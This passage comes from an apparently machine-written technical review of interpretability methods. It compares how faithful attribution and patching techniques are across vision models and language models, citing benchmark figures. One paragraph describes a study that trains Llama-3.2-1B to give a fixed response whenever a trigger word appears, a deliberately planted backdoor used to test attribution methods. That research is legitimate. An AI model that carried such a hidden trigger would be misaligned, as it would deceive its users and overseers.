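| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3.00 | −1.50 | 0.88 | 1.50 |

One correction removes most of the error for the small change, but for the large one it overshoots and gets the sign wrong, while five steps come close. A single correction doesn't help if the function is completely flat at the starting point. Suppose the output equals $a$ but can't exceed 1, and patching lowers $a$ from 2 to 0. The output falls by 1, but every derivative at the starting point is zero, so attribution patching predicts no change, with or without the correction. Five steps predict a fall of 0.8, because the last two start below the cap.

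Zhang and Wang found both patterns in language models. They measured the error on the five heads with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
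| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

On Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error. On factual recall, even five steps left most of the error. Integrated gradients along the path from $a$ to $a+\delta$ should converge to the exact effect, but with ten steps it too had an error of 40.6% on Gemma-2-2B. Either ten steps were far too few or something other than curvature causes much of the remaining error.

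The curvature came mainly from the rest of the network, not the patched component. The second derivative through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the component's curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

In GPT-2, a head known to detect repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. On Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of its warnings were correct. Zhang and Wang propose using the score to decide which components to correct, which makes sense when a false alarm adds only one calculation.

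### How far the shortcut can be wrong

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared the two kinds of patching in GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instruction, for example by changing "left" to "right" or deleting it, and patched layers in the part of each model that generates movements. They measured the output by its error against a recorded demonstration.

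The correlation between attribution patching's estimates and the exact effects measured by activation patching was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5. The estimates were worst for instructions with a reversed direction. For these, at four of π0.5's layers, attribution patching estimated an effect near zero or slightly positive, while activation patching found a strongly negative one. Leaving these instructions out raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they don't fully explain the low correlation. Wulff and Cangelosi say the broad trends in their attribution results still hold, but for π0.5 only the exact measurements seem safe to draw conclusions from.

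An exact decomposition of a model's output can still fail to predict the effects of interventions. A reward model, which scores responses for use in training a language model, computes its score as a weighted sum of its final activations. Each layer's direct contribution can be calculated, and the contributions add up to the score, as class activation maps add up to a class score. Nadaf compared these contributions with patching effects on about 695 pairs of responses in each of two reward models and found average rank correlations of −0.256 and −0.027. A contribution measures what a layer added directly to the final sum. Patching the layer also changes what every later layer computes, and those layers may compensate.

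### Altered activations can be out-of-distribution too

Activation patching usually copies only part of one real activation into another, and the combination may never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with activations that fill a disc. If the disc has radius 1 and is centred on the origin, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both lie on its edge. Patching the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. The paper shows that repeated patching of single coordinates eventually produces points outside the natural region, unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. In trained language models, three common kinds of intervention all produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones.

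This is harmless for some purposes. If the next layer ignores the direction in which an activation has moved, the output of that layer doesn't change. In other cases the altered activation can switch on a part of the network that is silent on real inputs. Grant and colleagues give a small example with four activations and three hidden units:

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\ u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5),\\ u_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4). \end{aligned}$$

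The network answers "A" if the sum of the units is positive. Each class has two natural activations. The intervention adds the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to turn a B into an A.

| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: $(0, 1, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
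| B: $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the intervention: $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the intervention: $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention works both times, but in the first case the answer comes entirely from $u_3$, which is inactive on every natural input. Success therefore doesn't confirm that the intervention has found how the network represents A. This is rerouting again, but here the test of an explanation causes it, rather than the explanation itself.

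Grant and colleagues note that moving the altered activation to the nearest point between the two natural A's removes the effect, and they suggest such projections as a safeguard. But all three units are zero at that point, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, so the network doesn't classify it as A either. A point between natural activations therefore won't necessarily produce a natural response.

An intervention can also do damage that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class and a context signal. Under the intervention, the network output A when the signal was weak but the third class when it was stronger, even though those stronger signals wouldn't have produced that class on any natural input. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and repeating it in different contexts. Nadaf's library similarly flags patched activations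 that lie far from ordinary ones and marks them as suspicious if they also have a large effect.

For methods that learn which directions to patch, Grant and colleagues propose penalizing the distance between the patched activation and the average of natural activations that have the properties the patch should produce. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without making the interventions less accurate. On artificial data with ten classes, training with the penalty alone lowered a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues don't present this as a full solution. A smaller departure from natural activations can still activate a silent unit, and they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

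### Scores for learned directions

Researchers often want to attribute an output to concepts instead of pixels, words or attention heads. For this, they can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a hidden activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions seem to correspond to recognisable concepts, and attribution methods can score them like any other feature.

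In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested such scores on film reviews, using GPT-2 Small and a dictionary of 32,768 directions for its seventh layer. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a review's sentiment from the strengths of these directions, and explained the probes with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. They then strengthened one direction at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in how likely "wonderful" was, relative to "awful", as the next word.

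Across 116 directions, the size of the SHAP scores had a rank correlation with the size of the intervention effects of 0.256 for a linear probe and 0.279 for a small neural probe. The correlations for sign were −0.054 and −0.157, neither distinguishable from zero. Yet for the neural probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them predicts the effect of an intervention.

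A simpler explanation for the linear probe's mismatch in sign is that averaging the SHAP scores left signs that were mostly sampling noise. As in the linear loan model, a direction's SHAP score is its weight times the gap between its strength and its average strength in a background sample. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these signed scores over 2,000 reviews from the same dataset as the background, so the gaps nearly cancelled. The weights aren't affected by this cancellation, and they had a correlation of 0.410 with the signed effects. Scores for single reviews aren't affected either, but their correlations with the signed effects of removing active directions were only 0.144 and 0.094.

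The interventions also measured effects on GPT-2's own output, while SHAP explained the probe. A probe can use a direction that GPT-2 ignores when choosing the next word. The weak correlations therefore show that explaining a probe is a poor way to find out what the language model uses, but they don't show that SHAP misdescribed the probe.

Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, or deleted the only sentiment word from a different sentence. They then measured how often the attribution scores ranked a direction that the edit had changed above one that it hadn't. The rate was 0.792 for additions and 0.520 for deletions, where guessing gives 0.5. They suggest that deletions are harder to detect because each one spreads small changes over many directions. Another likely reason is that the deleted word's directions are mostly inactive in the edited sentence,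 which leaves the attribution little to score. Grad-CAM had the same difficulty with the sheep that lacked a red square.

### Should faithfulness include the internal computation?

Two networks can give identical outputs for every possible input and still compute them differently. A test that only changes inputs and compares outputs can't distinguish between them. Some questions don't require that distinction, such as whether correcting one figure would change a loan decision, because the answer depends only on the outputs.

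EQO's maps support the claim that the network still gives the same answer if the highlighted pixels stay and a plain colour covers the rest. Readers usually take a heat map to mean that the network gave its answer because of those pixels, which is a stronger claim. Matching the output isn't enough to show this, because when the network processes the masked image, it may use features that played no role in the original prediction.

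Internal tests can also reject a good explanation. Suppose a network recognises a dog from either its face or its tail, and both are visible. The search for supporting channels might choose those for the face and stop once the probability has halved. A map that highlights the tail would keep most of its score with those channels set to zero, so $\rho$ would look like evidence of rerouting even though the network did use the tail. The result also depends on what replaces the channels, just as a deletion test depends on what replaces the pixels. Internal tests are therefore more useful for raising doubts about an explanation than for confirming it.

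Zhang and McMillan recommend adding a check such as $\rho$ or the black-image test before interpreting a high insertion score as faithfulness. This check is most clearly justified when a method has been optimised for the score, as with EQO or the ranking network of Møller and colleagues. In the main comparison on convolutional networks, the existing methods had such similar surviving shares that $\rho$ gave little reason to prefer one over another.

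## What happens when the right answer is known in advance?

Some researchers test attributions on cases where they know the right answer, as Yang and Kim did with pasted objects. They can generate the data themselves, train a network so that it has to use a particular feature, or write the network's formula by hand. The known answer reveals more about the network in some of these approaches than in others.

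### Questions about synthetic scenes

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used computer-generated pictures of three to ten shapes on a grey surface. The network is given a picture and a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The software that draws the pictures also records which pixels belong to each object, so the region the heat map should highlight is known, in this case the sphere. The network correctly answered 98.2% of the benchmark's 39,761 simple questions of this kind. The table shows the average share of a map's total score that fell on the right pixels.

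| Method | On the target object | On the target, large objects only | On any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

LRP passes the class score backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share among its inputs according to their contributions. Samek is one of its inventors, and the team tuned every method's settings on the benchmark. Some methods' scores depended heavily on these settings. For example, integrated gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour as its reference image, but 0.27 with black. The average colour is grey, like the background, so background pixels get almost no score whatever the network does, just as black pixels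 do with a black reference. This probably explains much of the 0.97 in the last column.

The benchmark didn't include occlusion, LIME or SHAP. The methods it tested that come closest to perturbation are SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which use noisy copies of the input. They beat the plain gradient on the target object, but with the noise levels and sample sizes their inventors recommend, their scores would have been at least 0.10 lower and little better than the plain gradient's.

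These results contradict ROAR, where integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings. Arras and colleagues think ROAR is too far removed from the original network. Their own test has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the network using the target object. They checked this with colour questions, whose answers are visible only on the object, and the three best methods' scores changed by at most 0.02. For shape questions, the network could also use the object's shadow, but an explanation that highlights the shadow is counted as wrong.

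### What the data contain and what the network uses

Many newer benchmarks make the same assumption. Domeniconi and colleagues placed simple shapes on crowded drawings and assumed that a network would use only the shapes, since the drawings don't predict the class. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark for tables of numbers, computes the correct scores from the function that generated the labels, not the trained network. It tests only examples that the network classified correctly, but a network can classify an example correctly without following that function. In ROAR's toy data, for example, a model could use uninformative features to cancel noise.

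Correlated features make this worse. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two features are nearly identical, and one good model relies on the first while another relies on the second. A faithful ranking has to change from one model to the other, so a ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one model or leave the two features unranked. This also applies to an answer key based only on the data, because it is the same for every model.

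In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds that carried no information about the class. With three gradient-based methods, 94% to 96% of the attribution fell on the shape for a convolutional network, but only 68% to 71% for a vision transformer. It is hard to tell whether the attribution maps were worse for the transformer or the transformer really responded more to the background.

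### Shortcuts that the network has to use

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, changed the labels so that a network could succeed only by using a planted feature. They took photographs of two similar bird species and kept each label with probability $r$, otherwise swapping it for the other. They then altered the images in one of the new classes, for example by adding a watermark. Without the watermark, no network can expect an accuracy above

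$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r).$$

At $r = 0.5$, the birds provide no information about the new labels, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using the watermark. Earlier benchmarks often couldn't guarantee which feature a network used. Zhou and colleagues found that on one set of dog and bird images with matching backgrounds, a network could do well using either the animal or the background.

A network can also use the absence of a feature. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, a network can tell them apart using only the top, where the second class has no watermark. The answer key therefore includes every place where a watermark could appear.

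They trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration, including blur and changes in brightness, and 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. SHAP did better than the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME. On average, 69% of its attribution fell in the altered region, which covered 40% of the image. That is far below the 100% they expected, and an evenly spread map would already get 40%.

Lee and colleagues trained a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to give one fixed response whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger word, then measured how much of the attribution went to that word. They tested two versions of the model, one of which responded to the trigger more reliably.

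| Method | Less reliable version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation (removing one word at a time) | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley values, by sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

All four methods that remove words beat integrated gradients, whose path between word vectors passes through points that correspond to no word. But the test suits ablation especially well. While the trigger is present, removing any other word doesn't change the output, so ablation should assign all the importance to the trigger.

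Sampling error alone can't explain the Shapley result, because words that never affected the output would score exactly zero in every sample. The other words must therefore affect the output when the trigger is missing, which is a real property of the model that the answer key leaves out. The low scores for the less reliable version also suggest that its output depended on much more than the trigger, so the key may have been wrong for that model.

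### Networks with a known formula

Lee and colleagues also built small networks by hand, so they knew exactly what each one computed. The table shows the mean squared error of several methods' scores.

| What the network computes | Integrated gradients | Shapley values, by sampling | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.179 | 0.470 |
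| One feature sets another's weight | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.099 | 0.128 |
| True if any feature is true | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.064 | 0.352 |

Neither family of methods is better in every case. Integrated gradients does poorly when two features cancel each other out, because the hidden gradients fall to zero and both features get a score of zero. Sampled Shapley values do better because they also cover cases where only one of the two features is present. KernelSHAP also estimates Shapley values, so its much larger errors probably come from the estimation.

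However, a known formula doesn't fully determine the correct scores. For example, occlusion and Shapley values give different scores for $\max(x_1, x_2)$. Lee and colleagues derived their correct scores by setting features to a reference value, usually zero, which favours methods that replace features in a similar way.

Testing against known formulas is a good way to expose software errors. In a network where some features could not affect the prediction, DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 with the default settings of Captum, a widely used library, because Captum applied a normalisation step to the wrong kind of output. When Lee and colleagues explained the raw scores and normalised them properly, the error fell to zero.

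### Measuring the answer on the trained network

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, derive the ground-truth explanation from the trained network. They remove one part of the input, such as a cartoon bird's wing, and record how far the output falls. They generate the data so that inputs with missing parts also occur in training, which avoids the out-of-distribution problem. The ground truth therefore describes what the network uses, even if the network is inaccurate.

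They tested nine methods on bird silhouettes, on the birds' outlines converted to time series, and on tabular data with three features. The table shows five of the methods. Similarity measures the overlap between the attribution and the key, where 1 is perfect. Separation measures how well the scores distinguish relevant pixels from others, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Silhouettes, similarity | Silhouettes, separation | Time series, similarity | Tabular data, similarity |
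|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | not tested | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | not tested | 0.642 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | not tested |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.601 |

On silhouettes, the gradient methods score slightly higher than the others on one measure and no better than chance on the other. LIME and KernelSHAP separate relevant pixels well largely because they work with super-pixels, which already divide the bird from the background. KernelSHAP may have failed on time series because the team treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature.

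The gradient scores almost perfectly on tabular data because of how the answer key is built. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lower a feature by one hundredth of its range instead of removing it, and the effect of such a small change is almost the gradient. LIME and KernelSHAP set features to zero, so they measure the effect of a much larger change. For the birds, the answer key is built by occluding whole body parts, so it misses redundant evidence, as occlusion does.

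### Explanatory inversion

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, suspect that explanations often work backwards, highlighting whatever goes along with the output instead of what produced it. They call this explanatory inversion and report it for LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and occlusion. Their score combines two quantities:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 + (1-F)^2}{2}}, \qquad F = \frac{\sum_j a_j\,|\Delta_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}.$$

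$\Delta_j$ is the change in the output when feature $j$ is masked, and both quantities are averaged over the inputs. $R$ is the correlation between changes in a feature's attribution and changes in the output when that feature is perturbed. A higher inversion score is worse.

To test the methods, Tan and colleagues added a feature that matched the answer but appeared only in the test data. In tabular data, they made an irrelevant column follow the target. In pictures of circles and squares, they added a bright corner pixel to every square, and in sentences they added a word such as "peach" to one class. The average inversion score rose by about 16 percentage points on tabular data, 12 on images and 5 on text. Perturbation methods were not consistently better or worse than integrated gradients.

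These numbers give weak support for the claim that explanations follow the output. For SHAP on a small neural network with tabular data, $R$ was 8.7% and the inversion score was 25.7%. The score would still have been 24.9% with $R$ at zero, so nearly all of it came from low $F$. But $F$ can be low even for a perfect explanation. In the max example, masking either feature alone leaves the output unchanged, so $F$ is zero for any nonzero attribution and the inversion score is at least 71%. The clearest evidence of reliance on the output is SHAP on text, where $R$ rose from 7.4% to 46.0% when the extra word was present.

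$R$ also penalises some correct explanations. In a linear model, $w_j x_j$ is exactly what feature $j$ contributes to the output compared with setting $x_j$ to zero. Changing $x_j$ changes this score and the output by the same amount, so their correlation is 1, the worst possible value.

The test also assumes that the network ignores the added feature because it wasn't useful in training. But a bright pixel in the corner is an unusual input, and the network may respond to it. On tabular data, the agreement between occlusion and the truly informative features fell from 91.3% to 86.5% after the change. Occlusion measures only changes in the output, so the network probably did respond to the added feature.

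Tan and colleagues' remedy, Reproduce-by-Poking, adds a perturbation check to any attribution method:

1. Compute the attribution $a_j$ for each feature.
2. Change feature $j$ slightly, by default three times, without changing the prediction, and recompute the attribution each time.
3. Average the absolute change in the feature's score to get $\delta_j$.
4. Replace $a_j$ with $a_j/(1 + \lambda\delta_j)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

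Adding the feature raised the inversion score, and the check made this rise smaller by an average of 1.8 percentage points across the three kinds of data. The rise became larger in 4 of 15 combinations of model and method. The inversion score without the added feature fell more, from about 25% to 16% on tabular data, 47% to 36% on images and 60% to 57% on text.

The check penalises unstable scores, so it does not penalise a wrong score that stays the same. Tan and colleagues offer a proof that the check always lowers $R$, but in the proof they redefine $R$ as one minus the correlation. They derive a lower correlation, which would raise $R$ under that definition.

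### A limit on what attributions can reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a user can tell from an attribution how the model behaves near an input, for example whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's risk score. Their theorem applies to methods with two properties:

- The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference inputs (completeness).
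- If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone (linearity).

Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires that some reference values lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models can combine any behaviour of interest near the input with linear pieces elsewhere. Modest ReLU networks can do this.

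An example with one feature shows the problem. If the input is $x = 1$ and the reference is 0, completeness requires the score to equal $f(1) - f(0)$.

| Model | Score | Behaviour near $x = 1$ | Output at $x = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | rises | 1.1 |
| $4x$ up to 0.5, then $3 - 2x$ | 1 | falls | 0.8 |
| $2x$ up to 0.5, then 1 | 1 | flat | 1 |
| $1 - x$ up to 0.5, then $x$ | 0 | rises | 1.1 |

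The first three models have the same score, but raising $x$ has a different effect in each. The first and last models are identical near the input but have different scores, because they differ at the reference. The construction extends to models with many features by linearity.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any two behaviours a user wants to distinguish, and any rule for deciding between them from the attribution,

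$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

These are the rule's worst-case chances of being right when the first or the second behaviour holds. A coin toss has a 0.5 chance in either case, so using the attribution isn't guaranteed to be better than guessing. The theorem doesn't show that attributions mislead for every network, since training might rarely produce models like those in the table.

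They therefore also tested the methods on trained networks, using five tabular and three image datasets. The tests measured how well each method could be used to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was near chance on images. The differences between methods here depended on how far from the input they evaluated the network, not on whether they used perturbation or gradients. The tests covered changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, which suits methods that stay close to the input.

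### Asking the model directly

The theorem limits only what people can infer from the attribution. A user can run the model on the changes in question to get information that the attribution leaves out. In the example, the output at $x = 1.1$ distinguishes the first three models.

One run may not be enough, because a model's output can stay the same at one nearby value and change at another. If the output changes noticeably over at least a tenth of the range of interest, the chance that $n$ random runs all miss that part is at most $0.9^n$, so 22 runs have about a 90% chance of detecting it. If the model ignores the feature, no run will ever show a change. Bilodeau and colleagues guarantee that a change has some minimum width by assuming a limit on how fast the output can vary.

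The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. By one estimate, about 20,000 runs would detect the effect of a ten-pixel watermark with over 90% probability and no false alarms. The user must also already suspect the watermark. Zhou and colleagues point out that for almost all datasets nobody can anticipate every such artefact, which is why people look at attribution maps.

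## Do the findings carry over to large language models?

A large language model (LLM) writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Explaining the answer by perturbation means finding out which parts of the prompt led to it. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, name three difficulties. The output is text, but attribution methods need a number. The prompt may contain a whole article. And each query takes too much computation to try thousands of masks per explanation.

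LLMs are also less predictable than classifiers. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and that removing a comma can change the answer. A changed answer is therefore weaker evidence that the removed text mattered.

### Turning an answer into a number

If the model reports token probabilities, software can keep the original answer and measure how likely the model would be to write it again. For an original answer $y$ of $\ell$ tokens and a perturbed prompt $x$, Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the average log-probability:

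$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

Suppose the two tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 given the full prompt, but 0.3 and 0.8 without one of its sentences. $S$ falls from −0.16 to −0.71, so occlusion gives the sentence a score of 0.55. The second probability stays at 0.8 because the formula conditions each token on the earlier tokens of the original answer. Given "Hou", the model will probably continue with "ston" whatever the prompt contains. If an answer has many such tokens, an important sentence can get a low score.

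Some services return only text, not probabilities. The model then has to write a new answer for each perturbed prompt, and software measures how similar it is to the original answer. Explanations based on similarity can differ from those based on probability. For summaries written by DistilBART, a small summarisation model, attributions based on probability had rank correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with those based on five similarity measures. Attributions based on the different similarity measures agreed better with each other, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.95.

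### Dropping sentences, then words

Monteiro Paes and colleagues' method, MExGen, saves queries by looking closely only at the parts of the prompt that seem to matter:

1. Split the text into sentences, leaving out instructions and the question.
2. Drop sentences, record the change in $S$, and give each sentence a score.
3. Split the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words and keep the others whole.
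4. Score this mixture of units in the same way.

For a text with 20 sentences of 20 words each, occluding every word takes 400 queries. Occluding every sentence takes 20. Splitting one sentence into its words then leaves 39 units, and occluding each of them brings the total to 59 queries.

MExGen can use occlusion or versions of LIME and SHAP that need less computation. C-LIME drops at most two or three units at once and uses 5 to 10 masks per unit. L-SHAP computes Shapley values using only a unit's near neighbours. These restrictions make redundancy harder to detect. If two distant sentences state the same fact, occlusion and L-SHAP can give both a score of zero, and MExGen may then never split either one.

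The main test compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, an existing method that scores spans of tokens. It removed the units each method ranked highest until 20% of the tokens were gone, and measured the area under the curve of the drop in output, so higher is better. The table shows four of the eight comparisons. XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail are collections of news articles.

| Model and task | Occlusion | C-LIME | L-SHAP | PartitionSHAP |
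|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, summaries of XSUM articles | 22.1 | 22.4 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles | 26.1 | 26.4 | 26.3 | 22.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, questions about a passage | 54.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 38.5 |
| Flan-UL2 (20 billion parameters), summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 33.2 |

All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight comparisons. Plain occlusion was at most 2.5 points behind the best version, so the more elaborate scoring added little. The test probably favours MExGen, because both drop a few units of text, while PartitionSHAP drops larger parts.

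The team also asked models to rank the parts of their own prompts by importance. For the much larger DeepSeek-V3, the model's own ranking scored 10.5 on XSUM articles, compared with 12.3 to 12.7 for MExGen. On CNN/Daily Mail articles the scores were nearly equal, at 13.5 for the model's own ranking and 13.5 to 14.1 for MExGen.

MExGen simply deletes text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tried filling gaps with words predicted by BERT, but found no measurable benefit.

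### Replacing tokens with predicted ones

An earlier method, by Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, depends on such predicted words. To explain one output token, it starts with random scores and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a random 30% of the prompt's tokens and replace them with tokens predicted by RoBERTa.
2. Measure the fall $\Delta p$ in the probability of the output token.
3. Add $\ln\frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}$ to the log-score of every replaced token, and subtract it from the others.
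4. Stop if the output token is still among the model's top three predictions when the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores are replaced.

The final scores are the exponentials of the log-scores, scaled to sum to 1. If $\Delta p$ is 0.6, a single step multiplies the importance of each replaced token, relative to the unreplaced ones, by 16. These changes accumulate, so a longer run tends to make the scores more extreme, whereas more samples in LIME or RISE give a more precise average.

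Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with other explanation methods on GPT and OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They used Soft-NC and Soft-NS, versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that mask tokens at random, with probabilities set by the tokens' importance scores. ReAGent did best in 17 of 18 comparisons, each based on results averaged over models or tasks.

The realistic replacements don't explain this success. They made the method much faster, but with no clear gain in faithfulness by its own tests. When Zhao and Shan used random tokens from the vocabulary instead, Soft-NC was higher for all six models and Soft-NS for four. Random replacement needed an average of 3,126 to 4,878 steps, depending on the model, compared with 108 to 364 for RoBERTa's predictions.

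### Adding noise that the prediction can survive

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, perturb these numbers directly. They draw a random noise vector $n$ and, for each token $i$, use a binary search to find the largest multiple $k_i$ that can be added to its embedding without changing the model's top prediction. They then apply the smallest of these multiples to one token at a time:

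$$a_i = p(x) - p(x \text{ with } k_{\min}\, n \text{ added to token } i), \qquad k_{\min} = \min_i k_i.$$

The model completes the prompt "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of" with "basketball". If this prediction survives noise of size 0.2 on "James" and at least 0.8 on every other token, Noiser adds noise of size 0.2 to each token in turn. Each token's score is the resulting fall in the probability of "basketball".

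The bound is meant to keep inputs close to the model's training data, but it guarantees only that the top prediction stays the same, and the altered embedding may not correspond to any word. The binary search also assumes that a prediction that changes at one noise level won't change back at a higher one. With ten search steps per token, a 1,000-token prompt needs 10,000 model runs before scoring begins.

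Ghasemi Madani and colleagues tested six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They summed Soft-NC and Soft-NS, each measured on a log scale where a random attribution scores 0.

| Method | Recalling facts | Completing a related word | Continuing a biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.48 | 1.54 |

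Eight of the nine competing methods have identical scores, to four decimals, in the middle column for two Gemma models of different sizes, so some of those entries are probably wrong. Noiser's bound seems to help. On factual recall, noise without the bound scored 1.09, while noise scaled by its expected length, which needs no search, scored 1.72. This scaling did better than Noiser's bound on both Gemma models.

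In another test, a separate 70-billion-parameter model was given the top-ranked half of the words and asked to complete the prompt. It succeeded with 51% of occlusion's selections and 45% of Noiser's. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues treat this as a test of plausibility, since a different model completes the prompt.

### How many words did each method keep?

ReAGent and Noiser both owe their best results to soft masking. To compute Soft-NS, software keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its attribution score and otherwise sets it to zero. For Soft-NC, it zeroes each embedding with that probability. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after masking, and $\Delta_0$ the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

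$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{kept}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{removed}}}{\Delta_0}.$$

Higher is better for both Soft-NS and Soft-NC, but giving every word a higher score can improve both, even when the attribution doesn't distinguish between words. Suppose one attribution gives every word of a ten-word prompt a score of 0.1, and another gives every word 0.4. The Soft-NS test keeps one word on average for the first and four for the second, so the second will usually get a better Soft-NS. It will usually get a better Soft-NC too, because that test removes more words for the second.

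A correction for this appeared in January 2026, from Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

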